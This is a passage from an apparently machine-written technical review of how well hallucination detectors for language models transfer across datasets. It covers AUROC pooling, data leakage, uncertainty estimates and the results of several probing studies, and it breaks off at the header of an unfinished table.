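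The stricter test leaves few target datasets. With only MATH and SVAMP held out, any statement about mathematics in general is based on two datasets.

### Why pooling changes AUROC

After testing a detector on several datasets, a researcher can compute an AUROC for each dataset and average them, or pool all the answers and compute a single AUROC. The two results can differ because AUROC compares pairs of answers, and pooling adds pairs of answers from different datasets.

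Let dataset *i* contain $h_i$ hallucinated and $c_i$ correct answers, and let $A_{ij}$ be the probability that a hallucinated answer from dataset *i* outscores a correct answer from dataset *j*, with ties counting half. There are $h_i c_j$ such pairs. With $H$ and $C$ for the total numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, the pooled value is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{1}{HC}\Bigl(\sum_i h_i c_i A_{ii}+\sum_{i\neq j}h_i c_j A_{ij}\Bigr).$$

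The mean of the per-dataset AUROCs uses only the $A_{ii}$ and weights them equally. Pooling brings in the $A_{ij}$ for different datasets, and it also weights each $A_{ii}$ by its number of pairs, so a dataset with very few errors hardly counts. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the same decomposition more compactly, as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

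where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same group.

If two datasets have 1,000 answers each, with error rates of 80% and 20%, a detector that only recognises which dataset an answer belongs to could give every answer from the first a high score and every answer from the second a low one. Together the datasets contain 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 correct answers, so there are a million ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one.

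- In 320,000 pairs, both answers come from the same dataset. They tie, which is worth 160,000 wins.
- In 640,000 pairs, the hallucinated answer comes from the error-prone dataset and the correct one from the other. The detector wins them all.
- In 40,000 pairs it is the other way round, and the detector loses them all.

That makes 800,000 wins in a million, or a pooled score of 0.80, compared with 0.50 within each dataset. The same arithmetic applies to the probe that only recognised questions about sport. With error rates of 78% and 4%, the extremes that Villani and colleagues observed, the pooled score would rise to 0.88.

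Pooling two datasets can also make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose each dataset has 1,000 answers, half of them hallucinated, and the detector ranks the answers perfectly within each dataset but scores every answer from one above every answer from the other. Pooling gives a million pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The detector correctly ranks the 500,000 pairs that lie within a dataset and the 250,000 whose hallucinated answer comes from the higher-scoring dataset, but it gets the remaining 250,000 wrong. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75, although the mean of the two separate AUROCs is 1.

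Deng and colleagues claim that evaluating on a uniform mixture of the test datasets is equivalent to averaging separability, the probability that AUROC measures, over the separate datasets. Both examples contradict this. The equivalence holds for averages of quantities computed on single answers, such as the average score or the accuracy at a fixed cut-off, but it fails for AUROC because two answers drawn independently from a mixture usually come from different datasets. With five test datasets of equal size and equal error rates, only a fifth of the pairs come from the same dataset, and a detector that is perfect within each dataset but has large score offsets between datasets would have a pooled AUROC of 0.60. In their appendix, they treat the pooled and per-dataset values as products of different protocols. Their main table averages per-dataset AUROCs, so the mistake affects the separability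 analysis but not that table.

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes the same effect in medical imaging, calls it the "AUC paradox" and reproduces it with simulated scores for two sets of patients. Combining the sets inflates the AUROC if the set the model scores higher has more cancers, and deflates it if that set has fewer. The paper suggests evaluating each set separately or, only if the offset between their scores is small, equalising their shares of positives. The example with two error rates of 50% shows why the offset has to be small.

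Pooling the datasets can be useful because a chatbot receives trivia and arithmetic mixed together, and a developer may want one cut-off for everything. The detector with the large offset would do badly with a single cut-off, which its per-dataset AUROCs don't show. But a pooled score can be high either because the detector's scores are well aligned across datasets or because it merely recognises the error-prone dataset. The pooled score is therefore misleading without the per-dataset scores, as happened with the RAGTruth benchmark in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), which a later section describes.

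*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses the unweighted mean over its four groups of questions for this reason. Each group's score should also be reported, because the mean can hide large differences. With answers from a Gemini model, agreement between repeated answers scored an average of 0.59, but the group scores ranged from 0.45 on audio questions to 0.72 on visual ones.

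### Easy and hard questions within a dataset

The decomposition also applies to questions within a single dataset. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), the model answers each question several times, and about 99% of the pairs compare answers to different questions. A certainty score called the logit gap reached 0.80 overall but only 0.58 between right and wrong answers to the same question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found that a description of the task, with no information about the attempt, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.83.

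Most hallucination datasets contain one answer per question, so they can't be used to compare answers to the same question. Even a per-dataset AUROC may therefore reflect how hard each question is. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that reads the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. The probe scored 0.85 across all problems but 0.50 between attempts at the same problem. Transfer experiments could check for this by including a baseline that uses only the question, or by sampling several answers to each question.

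### Leaks from the target dataset

A transfer score is too high if the researcher used labels from the target dataset to set up the detector. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three ways of choosing among versions of a trained model. One can pick the version that does best on held-out data from the training domains, on each training domain in turn when it is left out of training, or on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the third method an oracle because nobody has those labels when facing a new domain.

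For hallucination detectors, the most obvious risk is choosing the layer by its score on the target dataset, which inflates the reported result. Suppose that all 32 layers of Llama 2-7B have a true AUROC of 0.55 on the target, and that chance variation in the test set has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the layers varied independently, the highest-scoring one would reach about 0.61 on average. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but choosing the token as well multiplies the number of options. Kossen and colleagues report some of their transfer results for "a representative set of high-performing layers". Unless they chose those layers using source data alone, the absolute scores are somewhat too high, though the comparison between two types of probe is less affected because both scores are inflated in the same way.

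Other choices can leak in the same way:

- **The prompt.** Trying several wordings and keeping the one with the best target score is no different from choosing a layer.
- **The cut-off.** Fitting it on target data can raise accuracy or F1, as it did for Azaria and Mitchell, though not AUROC.
- **The sign.** Reversing the scores turns an AUROC of 0.21 into 0.79, but knowing that they need reversing requires target labels.

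These leaks can account for much of a reported advantage. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) notes that specialised methods lost most of their gains on Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, once researchers stopped selecting models on the test data. It also considers a compromise, setting aside a separate domain for model selection. When testing transfer to mathematics, this domain should not be mathematical, because choosing a layer on SVAMP and then testing on MATH would still use labelled mathematics. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends several test domains, because a single setting rarely suits all of them by luck. This only helps if the researcher uses the same layer for every test domain.

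Overlapping questions are a subtler form of data leakage. TriviaQA and NQ-Open may contain differently worded questions about the same fact, and a detector that has learned to associate the topic with errors will seem to transfer. Removing near-duplicates across datasets, as well as within them, prevents this.

Overlap between a dataset's training and test items widens the measured transfer gap, because it inflates the diagonal scores, where a detector is trained and tested on the same dataset. Deng and colleagues guard against this in CoQA but split Belebele only by item. Belebele consists of 900 questions translated into every language it covers, so a question can appear in French in training and in Spanish in the test. If they drew their 2,000 training items without regard to translations, about nine in ten test questions also appear in training in some language. Part of the drop from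 Belebele's diagonal score to the cells above and below it could then come from losing the benefit of memorised questions.

### How much uncertainty to report

Retraining a detector with a different random seed may change its scores. Vaddi and Vaddi trained each classifier with five seeds and compared the neurons selected in each run. For each pair of runs, on average, 47% of the neurons selected in either run were selected in both. Deng and colleagues tested SpikeScore's transfer from CoQA to MATH with six seeds, and the AUROC ranged from 0.729 to 0.742 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.740 to 0.763 for Qwen3-8B. Those seeds changed only the choice of follow-up prompts, so these ranges do not include the effect of retraining.

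The limited number of test answers usually matters more. A bootstrap estimates its effect by repeatedly resampling the test answers with replacement and recomputing the AUROC. Vaddi and Vaddi did this 1,000 times per cell, with between 26 and 264 answers in each cell. By the standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.60 has a 95% margin of about ±0.22 with 26 answers and ±0.07 with 264, assuming that half are hallucinated. In the smallest cells, a detector that fails to transfer can therefore have a similar AUROC to one that transfers reasonably well.

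When two detectors are compared on the same test answers, each bootstrap resample should contain the same answers for both, so that a resample with many easy answers doesn't favour either. This applies within a column of the transfer matrix, where the in-domain detector and the transferred ones are tested on the same dataset. If a dataset has several questions per passage, or several answers per question, the bootstrap should draw whole passages or questions, because answers from the same passage or question are not independent.

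Testing on more answers or with more seeds does not make up for having few datasets. The 30 off-diagonal cells of a six-by-six matrix all come from the same six datasets. Cells in the same row share a detector, and cells in the same column share test answers, so treating the 30 results as independent makes the interval too narrow. Vaddi and Vaddi shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times and found that a gap as large as theirs almost never arose by chance. This is good evidence that matching domains matters among these six datasets, but it can't be used to predict the score on a seventh.

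*Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) has the same problem with a handful of patient groups. It uses a random-effects model to combine the groups' AUROCs, separating real differences between groups from sampling error, and applies the Hartung-Knapp adjustment for small numbers of groups. If the groups are weighted equally, the adjusted interval is an ordinary *t*-interval over their scores. For the five perplexity scores behind the entry of 0.5876, the interval for the mean over datasets of this kind runs from 0.56 to 0.62. The range for a single new dataset is wider, from 0.52 to 0.66, and assumes that the new dataset resembles the other five.

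## Detectors trained on one dataset and tested on others

Deng and colleagues used the train-on-one protocol to test three conventional trained detectors: the mass-mean probe, the semantic entropy probe and SAPLMA. On all four language models, the three had a lower average AUROC on new datasets than perplexity, which needs no training. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the six source datasets and the five target datasets for each source.

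| Detector | Trained | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | yes | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.563 | 0.564 |
| Semantic entropy probe | yes | 0.527 | 0.528 | 0.521 | 0.527 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| Confidence stated in words | no | 0.498 | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.528 |
| Perplexity | no | 0.595 | 0.643 | 0.611 | 0.630 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.621 | 0.670 | 0.636 | 0.662 |
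| EigenScore | no | 0.646 | 0.696 | 0.664 | 0.694 |

Developers whose labelled answers come from a different kind of dataset would therefore usually do better to use perplexity, or EigenScore if they can sample several answers, than a detector trained on those labels. Trained detectors improve little with larger models. SAPLMA gains 0.01 between the smallest model and the largest, while EigenScore gains 0.05. PRISM, ICR Probe and SpikeScore, which were designed to transfer between datasets, do transfer better here, scoring between 0.70 and 0.79 on Llama-3.1-8B.

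Deng and colleagues attribute SAPLMA's poor transfer to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple, broad patterns before intricate ones. When they trained and tested within single datasets, SAPLMA needed far more training answers than SpikeScore before its AUROC levelled off. They infer that it relies on intricate cues specific to each dataset. This is doubtful because the mass-mean probe transfers slightly worse than SAPLMA, even though it uses only the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers and so cannot fit intricate patterns. The cause of these detectors' poor transfer seems to be present already in that difference.

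### Why multiple-choice sources do worst

SAPLMA's average hides large differences between source datasets. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with perplexity's mean on the same five targets for comparison.

| Source dataset | Answer format | SAPLMA | Mass-mean | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | short phrase | 0.636 | 0.612 | 0.642 |
| TriviaQA | short phrase | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.635 |
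| MATH | number or expression | 0.600 | 0.584 | 0.645 |
| SVAMP | number | 0.579 | 0.579 | 0.651 |
| CommonsenseQA | one of five options | 0.522 | 0.538 | 0.638 |
| Belebele | one of four options | 0.507 | 0.489 | 0.645 |

Each row leaves out a different target, but perplexity's narrow range shows that this hardly matters. The spread in SAPLMA's scores must come mostly from the source datasets. The two multiple-choice datasets are the worst sources for both SAPLMA and the mass-mean probe, and the same is true on the other three language models. With the benchmark's test sets, the 95% margin on such a mean is roughly ±0.02, so a SAPLMA detector trained on Belebele is no better than chance on average. (It could still be above 0.5 on some targets and below it on others.)

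A shortage of training data does not explain this, because SVAMP supplies only about 700 training answers and detectors trained on it still beat those trained on either multiple-choice dataset. Errors on multiple-choice questions are also not especially hard to detect, since EigenScore reaches 0.730 on CommonsenseQA and 0.705 on TriviaQA.

Lucky guesses are a more plausible cause, since they put the label "correct" on answers the model did not know. But they should do limited damage. Suppose 12% of the correct answers are lucky guesses, and that lucky and unlucky guesses have the same hidden states on average. The mass-mean direction is then

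$$\mu_{\text{wrong}}-\bigl(0.88\,\mu_{\text{known}}+0.12\,\mu_{\text{wrong}}\bigr)=0.88\,\bigl(\mu_{\text{wrong}}-\mu_{\text{known}}\bigr).$$

This is the same direction the probe would have found without lucky guesses, but 12% shorter, and its length doesn't affect how the probe ranks answers. Guessing makes the direction harder to estimate from a limited sample, but is unlikely to reduce the probe's performance to chance.

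The difference in answer format is a better explanation. SAPLMA reads hidden states at the last token of the answer. In trivia, this token completes a name the model produced from memory. In a multiple-choice question, it belongs to an option the model picked from a list, so the hidden state probably reflects how close the model came to picking another option. Trivia answers don't involve a choice between listed options.

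Belebele also has questions in many languages, so a probe trained on it may learn to predict errors from the language of the question. This would not help on the other five datasets, which are all in English.

If format is responsible, a detector trained on CommonsenseQA should do better on Belebele than on the other four targets. An average over all five cannot confirm this, but a study of individual neurons, described below, found a similar pattern.

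CoQA is the best training dataset for SAPLMA on three of the four language models. Training on it also lifts SAPLMA above perplexity by 0.01 to 0.05 on every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Deng and colleagues suggest that CoQA's conversational style suits their detector, which scores a series of follow-up turns. SAPLMA and the mass-mean probe also benefit from CoQA but don't use follow-up turns, so their gains must have another cause. CoQA's passages come from seven fields, which may make topic a less useful shortcut during training.

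### Conflicting results for semantic entropy probes

The semantic entropy probe comes last among the trained detectors on all four language models. It did better in the paper that introduced it, by Kossen and colleagues, whose experiments differ from these in several ways. On new datasets, their probe beat a linear probe trained on correctness in all six combinations of model and answer length, by 0.022 to 0.105. On the training dataset, the two were about level, with differences between −0.020 and 0.028.

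| | Original experiments | Six-dataset benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | high or low entropy | the entropy value |
| Layers | five adjacent ones, chosen for each probe | the last five for both |
| Token | last one before the end marker | second-to-last for the entropy probe, last for SAPLMA |
| Trained rivals | logistic regression | SAPLMA and mass-mean |
| Datasets | TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD, BioASQ | TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA, Belebele, CoQA, MATH, SVAMP |
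| Language models | Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Phi-3 | Llama 3, Qwen3 |

The training target probably matters little. Kossen and colleagues also tried soft labels, which retain more information from the entropy value, but early results showed no improvement.

The choice of layers could have given one probe an unfair advantage in the original experiments, where Kossen and colleagues picked each probe's layers by in-domain AUROC. On Mistral-7B, for example, the entropy probe used layers 28 to 32 and the correctness probe used layers 12 to 16. But on Llama-2-70B the two probes used almost the same layers, and the entropy probe still led by 0.079 in one setting and 0.022 in the other. Deng and colleagues used the last five layers, which Kossen and colleagues had also picked for the entropy probe on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

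Deng and colleagues may have misunderstood which token to use. Kossen and colleagues count the end marker as the last token, so their second-last token is the final token of the answer. If Deng and colleagues didn't count the end marker, their probe read one token too early, which for a one-token answer would be before the answer began. This might still make little difference, because Kossen and colleagues could predict entropy almost as well from the last token of the question.

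Kossen and colleagues normally gave the model no passages, even for SQuAD, so all four of their datasets tested factual recall. None included multiple-choice questions or mathematics. On Llama-2-7B, their probe's lead was particularly large on BioASQ, where recognising yes-no questions helps a probe predict entropy. If the model also answers those questions correctly more often than the rest, recognising them would help predict errors too.

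On the six-dataset benchmark, semantic entropy computed from sampled answers averages 0.670 on Llama-3.1-8B, so entropy predicts errors there. The probe scores 0.528, which suggests that it fails to predict entropy on unfamiliar datasets. That would fit the idea that the wider mix of datasets causes the probe's low score.

Another experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that the mix is only part of the reason. They trained the detectors on CoQA and tested them on TriviaQA questions accompanied by four passages from a search. Both datasets ask open questions about facts, yet the entropy probe scored 0.02 to 0.10 lower than SAPLMA on all four models. Running the original code on the six datasets would show how much of the conflict comes from implementation. In both papers, however, semantic entropy computed from samples did better on new datasets than a probe trained to predict it.

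### Transfer between tasks that need similar skills

Orgad and colleagues linked transfer to the type of task in 2024. They trained linear probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets. Besides trivia and mathematics, these covered working out what a pronoun refers to, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The probes transferred between tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts, but did no better than uncertainty scores computed from the model's raw token scores when the tasks called for different skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

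Raw token scores can be a much stronger baseline for a transferred probe than chance. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the lowest raw score among the tokens of the exact answer gives an AUROC of 0.89 on mathematics, while a probe trained on mathematics reaches 0.95. A probe trained on another task could score 0.85 on mathematics and still do worse than the raw score, which needs no labels. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same raw score gives only 0.71, so whether a transferred probe is worth using also depends on the model.

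When a probe fails to transfer between tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of the skill each task requires from the effect of its answer format. A film review has two possible labels, while a trivia question has thousands of possible answers, and the probe reads the tokens that contain the answer. If a probe trained on trivia fails on film reviews, the model may represent truth differently in the two tasks, or it may represent truth the same way in both and the probe may miss it because the answer tokens are so different. Asking the same trivia questions in open and multiple-choice form would help distinguish these explanations, because the format would change while the skill stayed nearly the same.

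### Questions with and without a passage

In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested how well detectors transfer between questions with a supporting passage and questions without one. They kept only questions the model could answer from memory, defined as at least four correct answers out of five samples.

The questions with a passage came from DisentQA, which includes passages edited to contradict the facts, such as one that gives the number of chromosomes in a human cell as 2. A model that favours the true answer, 46, is hallucinating under the study's definition because it departs from the passage. The questions without a passage came from TriviaQA, and each was preceded by three examples with wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France. These examples lead the model to miss some questions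 it would otherwise answer correctly.

A linear classifier predicted from a model's hidden states, before the model answered, whether it would hallucinate. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the classifier performed well above chance at most layers. It performed poorly when trained on either dataset and tested on the other, both on Llama-2-7B and on Goat-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B. Switching models reduced performance less than switching datasets. A classifier trained on Goat-7B's hidden states stayed above chance at every layer of Llama-2-7B when the dataset was the same.

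This failure is weak evidence against a general marker of truth, because the two definitions of hallucination are nearly opposite. A model given a passage hallucinates when it sticks to what it remembers, while a model without one hallucinates when it departs from what it remembers. A detector that tracked real-world truth perfectly would work on the trivia questions but fail on the edited passages.

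Other experiments suggest that the passage itself is a smaller obstacle. Kossen and colleagues added passages to TriviaQA questions, which raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. Their probe was trained only on questions without passages. Its predicted probability of high entropy was around 0.9 for most questions without passages, and fell when passages were added. The scores therefore move in the right direction when a passage makes questions easier, but the experiment does not test whether the probe can rank wrong answers above right ones when every question has a passage.

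The results of Deng and colleagues also show little barrier between datasets with passages and those without. SAPLMA generally transferred best when trained on CoQA, which supplies a passage with each question, although four of the five datasets it was then tested on have no passages. Having passages in both the training and test data brought no obvious benefit. When the CoQA-trained detector was tested on TriviaQA with retrieved passages, it scored between 0.60 and 0.64, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.597, below its average of 0.636 on the other five test datasets.

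### Hallucination neurons within and across domains

Two studies from 2026 trained detectors on individual neurons and reached different conclusions about transfer. Vaddi and Vaddi found an average transfer gap of 0.220 across six domains, with a gap of at least 0.160 on each of their five models. They conclude that different domains involve different "hallucination neurons". Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found useful transfer between three sets of factual questions.

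Both studies use the same kind of sparse classifier. On Gemma 3 4B, Cavus and colleagues' classifiers used between 4 and 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons. The matrix below shows how well these classifiers transferred between datasets.

| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | **0.811** | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | **0.969** | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | **0.702** |

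Detectors average 0.827 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.726 on the others. This gap of 0.102 is less than half the gap across six domains. Small differences in the table mean little, because the in-domain score on NQ-Open was 0.628 in one run and 0.702 in another.

Transfer between TriviaQA and BioASQ is very uneven. A classifier trained on TriviaQA scores 0.868 on BioASQ, while one trained on BioASQ scores 0.626 on TriviaQA. Part of this gap arises because BioASQ is easier to classify. Compared with a classifier trained on the target dataset, the TriviaQA classifier scores 0.101 lower on BioASQ, and the BioASQ classifier scores 0.185 lower on TriviaQA. BioASQ's yes-no questions may explain the remaining difference, since learning to recognise them doesn't help a classifier on TriviaQA. Cavus and colleagues did not test this explanation.

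A detector's cut-off may not transfer to a new dataset even when its ranking of answers does. The NQ-Open classifier has an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ but a balanced accuracy of only 0.540. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of hallucinated and correct answers that a detector classifies correctly, so chance is 0.5. The classifier ranks the answers well but puts nearly all of them on the same side of its cut-off.

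#### Distance between domains

The distance between domains probably explains part of the disagreement. Cavus and colleagues used three datasets of open factual questions, while the six domains used by Vaddi and Vaddi differ in subject, answer format and type of task. But distance alone cannot explain why transfer between TriviaQA and BioASQ is better in one direction than the other, since the distance is the same both ways.

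The studies also selected their questions differently. Cavus and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or never. This excludes questions that the model gets right only some of the time, and probably raises all their scores. Applying both selection methods to the same model would show how much of the difference remains.

The results of Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that answer format matters at least as much as subject. Their best transfer is between law and school science, with mean scores of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. On Mistral-7B, these rise to 0.873 and 0.845. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both subjects require structured reasoning, but law and science are also the only multiple-choice domains among the six.

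On Mistral-7B, the law and science classifiers score 0.351 and 0.393 on trivia, the one domain with free-text answers. With 142 test answers, both scores are too low to be due to chance. The classifiers tend to rank correct trivia answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. They might do this if they rely on a cue tied to choosing from a list, which could mean something different, or nothing, in free text. It is less obvious why a shared reasoning mechanism would produce this reversal. Reliance on such a cue would also fit the poor results of classifiers trained on multiple-choice datasets in the six-dataset benchmark.

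#### Whether the sentiment and code tasks measure hallucination

Two of the six domains hardly involve hallucination in the usual sense. In the financial task, the model classifies a sentence from a financial text as positive, negative or neutral. In the code task, it classifies a program by whether it contains a security vulnerability. A wrong label counts as a hallucination under the broad definition because it disagrees with the reference answer, but the model has misclassified its input rather than made up a fact.

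Tasks with so few possible answers also let a classifier succeed without recognising errors. If a model calls almost every program vulnerable, its errors are the safe programs, and a classifier can predict them by recognising safe code. Such a classifier could score far below 0.5 on another domain, because a cue associated with answering "yes" might go with errors in one dataset and with correct answers in another. Vaddi and Vaddi instead interpret such scores as a sign that the same neurons play opposing roles in different domains.

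Detection on the code task is poor even within the domain, at 0.585, and the confidence interval includes 0.5 for two of the five models. Models of this size may be guessing on many of the programs, and with only two possible answers, lucky guesses would lower even a good detector's score.

However, the main result does not depend on finance and code. Without them, the other four domains average 0.826 on the diagonal and 0.598 elsewhere, and the gap rises slightly to 0.228. Dropping moral judgement as well, which leaves trivia, law and science, gives a gap of 0.205.

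#### Different neurons, similar signals

The conclusion that each domain has its own hallucination neurons is harder to defend. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one and discard the others, and small changes in the data can alter which one it keeps. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had left out. When they used a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the selected neurons remained among the top-ranked ones.

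Switching off the selected neurons also had little effect. Vaddi and Vaddi found that it changed the hallucination rate within a domain by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cavus and colleagues measured a statistically significant drop in accuracy on TriviaQA, but only from 49.6% to 47.2%, and accuracy was 48.2% when they switched off random neurons from the same layers instead.

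Cavus and colleagues selected no neurons in common for BioASQ and NQ-Open, yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open scored 0.809 on BioASQ. Two classifiers can therefore use different neurons and still respond to much the same signal.

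## Transfer between factual questions and mathematics

A probe trained on trivia can predict a model's errors on other factual questions and on simple sums, but on mathematical word problems it does little better than chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found this pattern in six language models. The six-dataset benchmark hides it by averaging results for mathematics with those for other targets.

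### A probe that reads only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a mass-mean probe, but they read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The probe therefore predicts whether the model is about to fail.

They gave the model three worked examples and a question, stored the hidden state, let the model answer at temperature 0 and compared the answer with the reference. A question's score is the projection of its hidden state onto the mass-mean direction, with the sign reversed so that a high score predicts a correct answer. They chose one layer per model using only 10,000 TriviaQA questions, so labels from the other datasets did not influence the choice, and then set those questions aside.

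They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets. They built three of these from public tables, with questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic event. The other two are a set of 6,000 arithmetic questions, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC of the trivia-trained probe for each model, followed by averages for the probe and two baselines.

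| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
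| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |
| **Probe, mean** | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.842 | 0.665 | 0.834 | 0.557 |
| **Question embeddings, mean** | 0.807 | 0.657 | 0.683 | 0.613 | 0.444 | 0.575 |
| **Stated confidence, mean** | 0.572 | 0.577 | 0.631 | 0.553 | 0.612 | 0.543 |

In the stated-confidence baseline, the model gives a percentage for how likely it is to answer correctly. The other baseline uses an embedding of the question instead of the model's internal states. A separate OpenAI system produces this embedding, a vector of 3,072 numbers that represents the question's meaning, and a logistic regression trained on TriviaQA uses it to predict which questions the model gets wrong.

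The embedding classifier beats the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but does worse than the probe on the other factual datasets. It has probably learned which trivia topics the model is weak on, which helps little with questions about cities or birth years. The probe's better transfer is therefore good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the model's own knowledge that isn't in the wording of the question.

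Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that the probe transfers better than both baselines everywhere except GSM8K, but their results contain two other exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scores 0.913 on arithmetic, compared with 0.835 for the probe, and the embedding classifier beats the probe on medals for Qwen 2.5 7B. On GSM8K, the embedding classifier is slightly ahead on average, so the trivia probe's access to the hidden states gives it no advantage there.

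### Simple sums and word problems

The probe fails on GSM8K even though it does better on arithmetic than on the trivia it was trained on, so numbers alone can't explain the failure. Numerical answers can't explain it either, since birth years are also numbers.

Errors in arithmetic may be easy to detect. The questions include sums, differences and products such as 531 × 955, and a model that has to answer immediately is much more likely to get the products wrong. Suppose a third of the questions are products, and the model gets 45% of those right and 97% of the rest. A detector that only recognised multiplication would have an AUROC of 0.86, about as high as any score in the arithmetic column. Computing a separate AUROC for each operation would show how much of the probe's success comes from recognising multiplication. GSM8K has no such obvious cue, because most of its problems are short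 stories with everyday objects and small numbers, and the difficulty is in working out how the quantities relate.

Training the probe on more trivia questions would not help it transfer to mathematics, since its score on GSM8K stays near chance at every training size. On the factual datasets, the probe works well after training on as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 are enough to match the result from the full 48,540.

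Choosing a different layer helps only a little. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used GSM8K's own labels to pick the best layer for GSM8K, which inflates the result, and the AUROC still ranged from only 0.55 to 0.68. For Ministral 8B the best layer was layer 2 of 36, before the model has done much processing, so the probe may have been using a surface feature of the question.

The hidden states contain some information about errors on GSM8K, since a probe trained on GSM8K itself classifies 65% to 67% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia probe. These are presumably balanced accuracies, because the models solve only 11% to 44% of the problems and a constant guess would otherwise score far from 50%. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a balanced accuracy of 66% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72.

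The trivia probe's balanced accuracy of 50% understates how well it ranks answers, because it also reflects a badly placed cut-off. On the cities dataset, the probe for Ministral 8B also has a balanced accuracy of 50%, despite an AUROC of 0.840. Comparing the AUROCs, 0.557 for the trivia probe and roughly 0.72 for the GSM8K probe, therefore gives a better estimate of the loss from training on trivia instead of GSM8K.

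#### Training on the other datasets

Directions learned from the smaller datasets transferred less reliably than the one learned from TriviaQA. Some, such as those from cities and birth years, worked well on other datasets, but others worked only on their own. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the variety of topics in TriviaQA leaves fewer dataset-specific patterns for a probe to learn. Directions transferred well between more pairs of datasets in Llama 3.3 70B than in the other models.

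The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, with cities and birth years the main exception. For mass-mean probes, the angle matters directly. If $w_s$ is the direction from the source dataset and $w_t$ the direction from the target, the average score of correct target answers exceeds that of hallucinated ones by

$$\frac{w_s^\top w_t}{\lVert w_s\rVert}=\lVert w_t\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

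where φ is the angle between the two. At a right angle the two averages are equal, and the AUROC will usually be close to 0.5. A small cosine can still give a useful AUROC if the scores within each class vary little.

Azizian and colleagues also found SVAMP and GSM8K isolated from other datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual correctness and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions. But their trivia direction works on arithmetic, so any division is more likely between single-step and multi-step questions.

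### An earlier test with retrained models

Kadavath and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2022. They trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They added an extra output to the model and retrained the whole model with it, which goes further than training a probe. The extra output gives its score at the end of the question, as the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues does.

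To get training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which trained the output to predict the share of correct answers. For the AUROC, a question counted as known if more than half of its sampled answers were correct. The results below are for their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters.

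| Test task | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
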